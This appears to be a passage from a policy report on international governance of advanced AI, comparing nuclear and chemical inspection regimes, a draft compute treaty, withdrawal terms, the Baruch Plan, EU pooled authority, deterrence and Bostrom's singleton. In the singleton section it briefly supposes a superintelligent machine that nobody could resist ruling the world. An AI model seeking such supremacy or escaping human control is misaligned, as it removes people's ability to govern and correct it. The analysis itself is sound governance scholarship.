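| Arrangement | Access | What the host may refuse | Use of the strongest power |
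|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Routine visits to declared material; special inspections elsewhere | Particular inspectors | Romania invited a special inspection in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Additional Protocol | Wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice | The protocol itself, which is voluntary; sensitive details | Inspectors use short-notice access regularly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspection of any suspected site | Sensitive details, but not the inspection | No state requested one in the first 25 years |
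| Draft compute treaty | Challenge inspection within 24 hours | Particular inspectors; the United States and China can veto | Untested |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. When North Korea refused inspectors access, the IAEA could report the refusal to the Security Council but could not force entry.

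The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further on paper. Any party can demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the convention's 41-member council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under "managed access", it can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. The United States' 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with the convention.

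This precedent supports the case for compute inspections less than it seems to. An inspector can look for nerve agent without examining the site's computers, because the evidence is chemical, but in a data centre the computers hold the evidence. It is also unclear why there have been no challenge inspections. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or governments may have feared retaliation or the exposure of their intelligence sources. States have been willing to grant outsiders a legal right of entry, but the convention offers little evidence of what they would do if a rival used that right at a sensitive site.

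### Sovereignty or secrecy?

A government can object that foreign inspectors have no right to be on its territory, or that they will learn too much while there. The first objection concerns Westphalian sovereignty, and the second concerns secrecy. Officials may well raise both together, but the two objections would need different arrangements to resolve them.

Cold War arms control shows the difference between refusing foreign inspectors and limiting their access. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. After making that offer, Moscow could hardly maintain that outsiders had no right to enter. The two sides also disagreed over procedures, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify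 from abroad. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side accepted the other's inspectors outside a former missile factory for up to thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles, but could not enter the factory.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough transparency to detect cheating, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. They set this out in a model in which one state might secretly arm while another watches. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a deal without inspections deters cheating if

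[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that the cheater stands to lose, G is the gain from becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that λ is 0.1, G is 10, k is 0.2 and S is 2. Cheating is then worthwhile unless τ is at least one-third. If satellites detect only one effort in five, the parties need inspections to raise τ to that level. But inspections may give the watcher enough of a military advantage that it has reason to break the deal itself. If every inspection regime strict enough to catch cheating has that effect, no deal is possible.

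Their evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of global arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while limits on large warships succeeded because spies could verify them. American and Soviet negotiators mostly limited weapons that each side could count from outside, and accepted inspections when the risk of exposure was low. Iraq is the least clear case, because a government that fears foreign-backed overthrow is worried about its independence as well as its secrets. The other two are better evidence that governments were protecting secrets, because a government that rejected foreign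 inspection on principle would not have accepted it when it would reveal less.

Compute treaties would face the same trade-off. Daley notes that one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Records of its chips, connections and usage could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are. Advances in AI increase this risk, because an analyst could extract more from the same records, including those collected years earlier.

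Privacy-preserving verification is meant to address the secrecy objection. One example is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator might use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without disclosing the code or data. If such methods worked against a determined state, they would answer much of the objection. Daley points out that someone would still have to decide how much remaining risk a government should accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence.

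Such proofs could also reduce the need for foreign inspectors, but this would help with the sovereignty objection only if outsiders gained no power to command. A chip could reveal nothing except a valid proof of compliance and still contain a switch that a foreign council controls. That chip would satisfy a government worried about espionage but alarm one worried about outside authority. An inspector who sees everything but can only write a report would have the opposite effect.

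### The right to leave

A state that can withdraw from a treaty keeps some control over its obligations. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) ranks four properties that the conditions for ending or loosening a compute treaty should have. The first is accuracy, meaning that the limit should loosen only once the parties have dealt with the danger. The second is preserving sovereignty, which ranks ahead of verifiability (whether everyone can tell that a condition has been met) and precedent. Finke reasons that governments' views of AI may change quickly, and that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.

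Finke recommends letting a state leave the treaty in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might leave a signatory bound by the limit while the outsider caught up. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, so most required longer notice. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

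Easy exit makes a treaty less frightening to join, but it also weakens the limit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites earlier theoretical work in which exit clauses encourage states to participate and long notice periods discourage sudden opportunism. A state that kept 100,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in the four months after leaving, a thousand times the draft's limit. Other parties might start preparing for that as soon as they received notice, and some might give notice themselves.

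Scher and colleagues chose much stricter terms for withdrawal. Their draft recognises a state's right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must hand over or disable all its registered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. This protects the limit by removing most of the reason for leaving, but it also makes the right to withdraw nearly useless to a government that wants to resume AI development.

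### Contract or coercion?

Whether a compute treaty would be a bargain or an imposition depends partly on who signs it. The draft would be a contract, in Krasner's sense, between the United States and China. Both would give up a great deal, but each would expect to gain and could veto the Council's decisions.

Suppose a smaller country imports all its AI chips and would lose its supply if it refused to sign. If it shares the fear of superintelligence and would have joined anyway, the treaty is still a contract. If it would rather have kept buying chips without inspections, the two powers have taken that option away, and its signature fits Krasner's category of coercion. The signature would probably still be legally valid, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids agreements obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force but does not mention economic pressure in that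 rule.

The smaller country would also be accepting terms that could change without its consent. The Executive Council can amend the treaty for every party by agreement among its own members, so the United States and China could later lower the compute limit or add new inspections.

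## Does controlling advanced AI require an authority above states?

A country that joined the draft compute treaty without a seat on its Executive Council would come under supranational authority, because the Council's decisions would bind it even if it opposed them. Most other proposals for governing AI internationally would give international bodies much less authority over states. They range from discussion forums to a joint project that alone could build the most advanced AI.

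### From forum to monopoly

The UN's expert panel and its Dialogue on AI can only inform and recommend. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a general treaty with separate protocols for specific problems. Under conventions of this type, a state can usually join the main treaty and decline any of the protocols.

A certifying body would put more pressure on states without giving them orders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country's regulation of civilian AI meets international standards. According to a summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), certified countries would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified ones and might also refuse to sell them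 specialised chips. An uncertified state could still pass whatever AI laws it liked, but if it relied on imported chips, it might have little more choice than Serbia had when it sought recognition in 1878.

An inspectorate could enter sites and report what it found. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported an AI body similar to the IAEA. As with nuclear inspections, a host government could still refuse entry and face the consequences.

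States no longer consent to each decision if an international body can stop a training run over a government's objection. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, and the Council can order a violator to give up its AI hardware. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can change the compute limits for 30 days without the Council's approval. The United States and China can veto any of these decisions, so only the other parties would be under a supranational authority.

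The most ambitious proposal is a joint project with a monopoly on advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, but say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project might be one condition for lifting the halt they propose.

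| Institution | Strongest power over a state | Does the state consent to each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum or scientific panel | Recommend | Yes |
| Certifying body | Withhold a certificate, which costs trade | Yes, under economic pressure |
| Inspectorate | Enter sites and report | Yes, though refusal may breach a treaty |
| Licensing body with binding votes | Forbid or stop a training run | No, unless it has a veto |
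| Joint project with a monopoly | Forbid all rival development | No, unless it has a veto |

Governments need not choose just one of these. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect many overlapping institutions, so a state might accept binding votes on one narrow danger and only advice on the rest.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an American plan that combined licensing with a monopoly for atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, control the supply of uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Violators would face swift punishment, and Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape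 it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He defended the veto, and later told the Security Council that the authority's powers would mean interference in states' internal affairs and economies. In December the Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb the following year.

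Gromyko's words support the view that the plan failed because of sovereignty. His objection had substance, because foreign managers would have run part of the Soviet planned economy under a body in which the Soviet government expected to be outvoted.

However, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The plan also required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its work while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build more. In June 1947 Moscow offered to let an international commission periodically inspect declared atomic facilities, so it evidently did not reject all foreign inspection on principle.

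Distrust and the American monopoly therefore explain the failure better than a general commitment to Westphalian sovereignty does. But they do not explain all of it, because the Soviet Union never offered to accept foreign ownership or punishment without a veto. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, the two sides might have agreed on inspections, but probably not on the authority Baruch proposed.

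### Pooled authority in Europe

European governments have accepted something closer to what Baruch wanted. In many areas of European Union law, a measure can pass the council of national ministers with the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population, and outvoted governments must comply. The EU has no army to compel them. When Hungary did not pay a €200 million fine over its asylum policy in 2024, the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds.

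The 1957 Euratom treaty has a version of Baruch's ownership rule. The European Atomic Energy Community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, though companies and governments keep the right to use them. But the treaty exempts material for defence, and France tested an atomic bomb in 1960.

That exemption shows the limits of the comparison with AI. EU members pooled authority over trade, farming and product rules long before anything that affected their survival, and national security remains a national responsibility. Trager and colleagues likewise leave military AI out of their proposal. But a body meant to prevent a dangerous AI system could not safely exclude military AI, because a defence ministry might build that system. EU members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020, without endangering the others' existence. And an AI agency could not deduct fines from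 payments to the United States or China, since they would be funding it.

### States that refuse to join

The EU can function even if neighbouring countries stay outside it, but a halt on advanced AI might fail if some countries don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for the next country to catch up.

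The draft treaty denies AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside it. If a state still appears to be developing superintelligence, the parties would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using sabotage or military force against its AI hardware. Force would have to be proportionate and a last resort, and could not be used to seize territory or change a regime. The parties also promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions.

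The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country that never signed could therefore face an attack for training a model no larger than one now in public use.

International law offers little support for using force against a state that has not agreed to restrict AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and its results may be months away. In 1981 the Security Council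 unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel considered a future threat. The Council could lawfully authorise force against a dangerous AI project, but any permanent member could veto it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence instead of a treaty organisation. They argue that a great power will sabotage a rival's AI project, if it can, rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence or risk losing control of it. Each power would therefore hold back, expecting the others to disable its project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They want states to agree on what would provoke a response and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

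This arrangement needs no authority above states, but it depends on threats to violate their territory. Sabotaging a foreign data centre to make a government abandon its AI programme would probably breach the rule of non-intervention, and destroying one by force would breach the UN Charter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that deterrence could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it. It adds that if developers learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

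A more general justification for acting against non-parties comes from contingent sovereignty, the theory that a state is immune from outside interference only if it meets certain obligations. Its supporters developed it mainly with governments that massacre their own people in mind, and pointed to NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. Applied to AI, it would mean that a state loses its immunity if it lets a project on its territory endanger everyone else.

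The *Corfu Channel* case counts against that conclusion. The International Court of Justice found against Albania, but it also ruled that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by later sweeping the mines without permission. Albania's failure did not give Britain the right to enforce the law itself. The theory also leaves open who decides that a state has forfeited its immunity. The United States and China have the most advanced AI projects, so they would be the first to lose their sovereignty if dangerous development cancelled it, but in practice only weaker states would be at risk.

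### Bostrom's singleton

An authority that could overrule even the United States and China would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

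A world government is only one form a singleton could take. Bostrom also allows for a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, all advanced cultures converging on the same values, and a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. A singleton could contain many independent groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

An AI licensing agency could have the power to stop any training run without being a singleton. It could not tax anyone or redraw a border, and a few governments acting together could abolish it.

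Bostrom argues for stronger global governance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that finds it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing harm, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half for over a decade. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* points out that Bostrom considers the truth of the hypothesis an open question.

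If a technology let one person destroy a city, every country would need policing that could stop such attacks in advance. Countries would also need a way to restrain one another if a technology rewarded whichever government struck first. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

The need for supremacy over states comes from the word "general", because controlling one known danger may require authority over only one activity. For example, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer by regulating their own industries, backed by limits on trade with non-parties. Similar controls might be possible for advanced AI as long as it depends on large numbers of specialised chips. But nobody can list in advance the activities that unknown technologies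 will make dangerous. An institution meant to deal with all of them would need an open-ended right to decide what to control next, and the power to enforce its decisions against any state.

Controlling even a single activity can require superior power if a strong state resists. An AI agency could probably restrain a small country with sanctions, but it could restrain the United States against its will only if it were more powerful than the United States. An authority over AI can therefore remain limited only if the strongest states agree to it.

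In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If Hanson is right, there is much less reason to build an institution to guard against dangers nobody has identified.

States could survive under a singleton and keep their international legal sovereignty, which depends only on recognition by other states. The Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own seats at the United Nations from 1945, although Moscow governed both. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Governments under it could hold elections and exchange ambassadors, but they would lose their Westphalian sovereignty because an outside power could overrule them at home. A singleton based on shared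 values might be an exception, because no outsider would need authority in a state's territory if every government freely enforced the same principles in its own.

### Tyranny, error and self-government

Bostrom himself makes much of the case against a singleton. When one state turns tyrannical or ruins its economy, people can leave, other states can intervene, and reformers can follow the example of more successful societies. If a singleton went bad, there would be no one outside it to help. Surveillance and other security technologies might also let it suppress every internal challenge, which could make it permanent.

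The same objection applies to honest mistakes. If a world authority banned a useful technology or approved a dangerous one, no country could try the alternative and show that the authority was wrong. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could preserve different societies within itself. This diversity would help people find better policies, but it would last only as long as the singleton permitted it.

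Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their treaty is authoritarian by comparing it with the alternative. They argue that if companies keep racing, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. This is a good defense of a treaty that prevents anyone from building superintelligence, but a much weaker defense of a joint project to build it, because the project's directors could become those few people.

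A world authority would also weaken self-government, since citizens of any one country would have little influence over it. Defenders can reply that people already have no vote on the risks foreign AI companies impose on them, so a shared institution might give them more say than they have now. That would depend on its voting rules. Under the draft treaty, for example, voters in Nigeria or Brazil would have no representative on the Council.

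### Wendt's world state

The American theorist Alexander Wendt argued in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003) that an authority above states, with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, will form whether or not anyone plans it. He guessed that this will take one or two centuries. In his account, individuals and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when they are denied this. As weapons become more destructive, those fights do too much damage, so states gradually accept limits on violence, then a duty to defend one another, and finally a common power that enforces both. National governments and even national armies could continue under it.

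Vaughn Shannon, a political scientist, objected in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for human choice. Leaders who see a world state coming may decide to prevent it. Wendt's mechanism can also work in reverse, because a nation that feels ignored by a world state may demand independence. Destructive wars do not always produce a common authority either. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more destructive, but those powers have mostly relied on deterrence.

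Wendt expects a despotic world state to be unstable because people denied recognition would keep resisting. Bostrom's worry about surveillance directly challenges this, since resistance cannot bring down a government that detects all of it early. Wendt's forecast of one or two centuries is also of little use to governments that may face superintelligence much sooner.

### Would it take a crisis?

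In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) claim that rapid progress on governance may be possible only once the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. They argue that an AI crisis could weaken vetoes and make governments cooperate, and they urge governments to prepare treaty texts, emergency procedures and technical expertise in advance.

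States have cooperated more after some disasters than others. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they agreed within five months on conventions about notifying and assisting one another. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, which led to reforms in Britain but few internationally. Governments responded to COVID-19 largely on their own, despite millions of deaths.

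These cases make it plausible that a crisis can speed up agreement, especially when it hurts all the major powers at once and suitable institutions already exist. They do not show that a crisis is necessary, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose a few prominent disasters and did not compare them with agreements reached in calmer times. There is even less evidence that a crisis would produce an authority above states. The 1986 conventions gave inspectors no right of entry, and the Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, but even in 1945 the great powers kept their vetoes.

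Some campaigners think waiting is too dangerous. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees Britain's G20 presidency as an opportunity if the United States and China take part. Governments can write new rules after a financial crash or a nuclear accident, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, governments might not survive its first serious failure.
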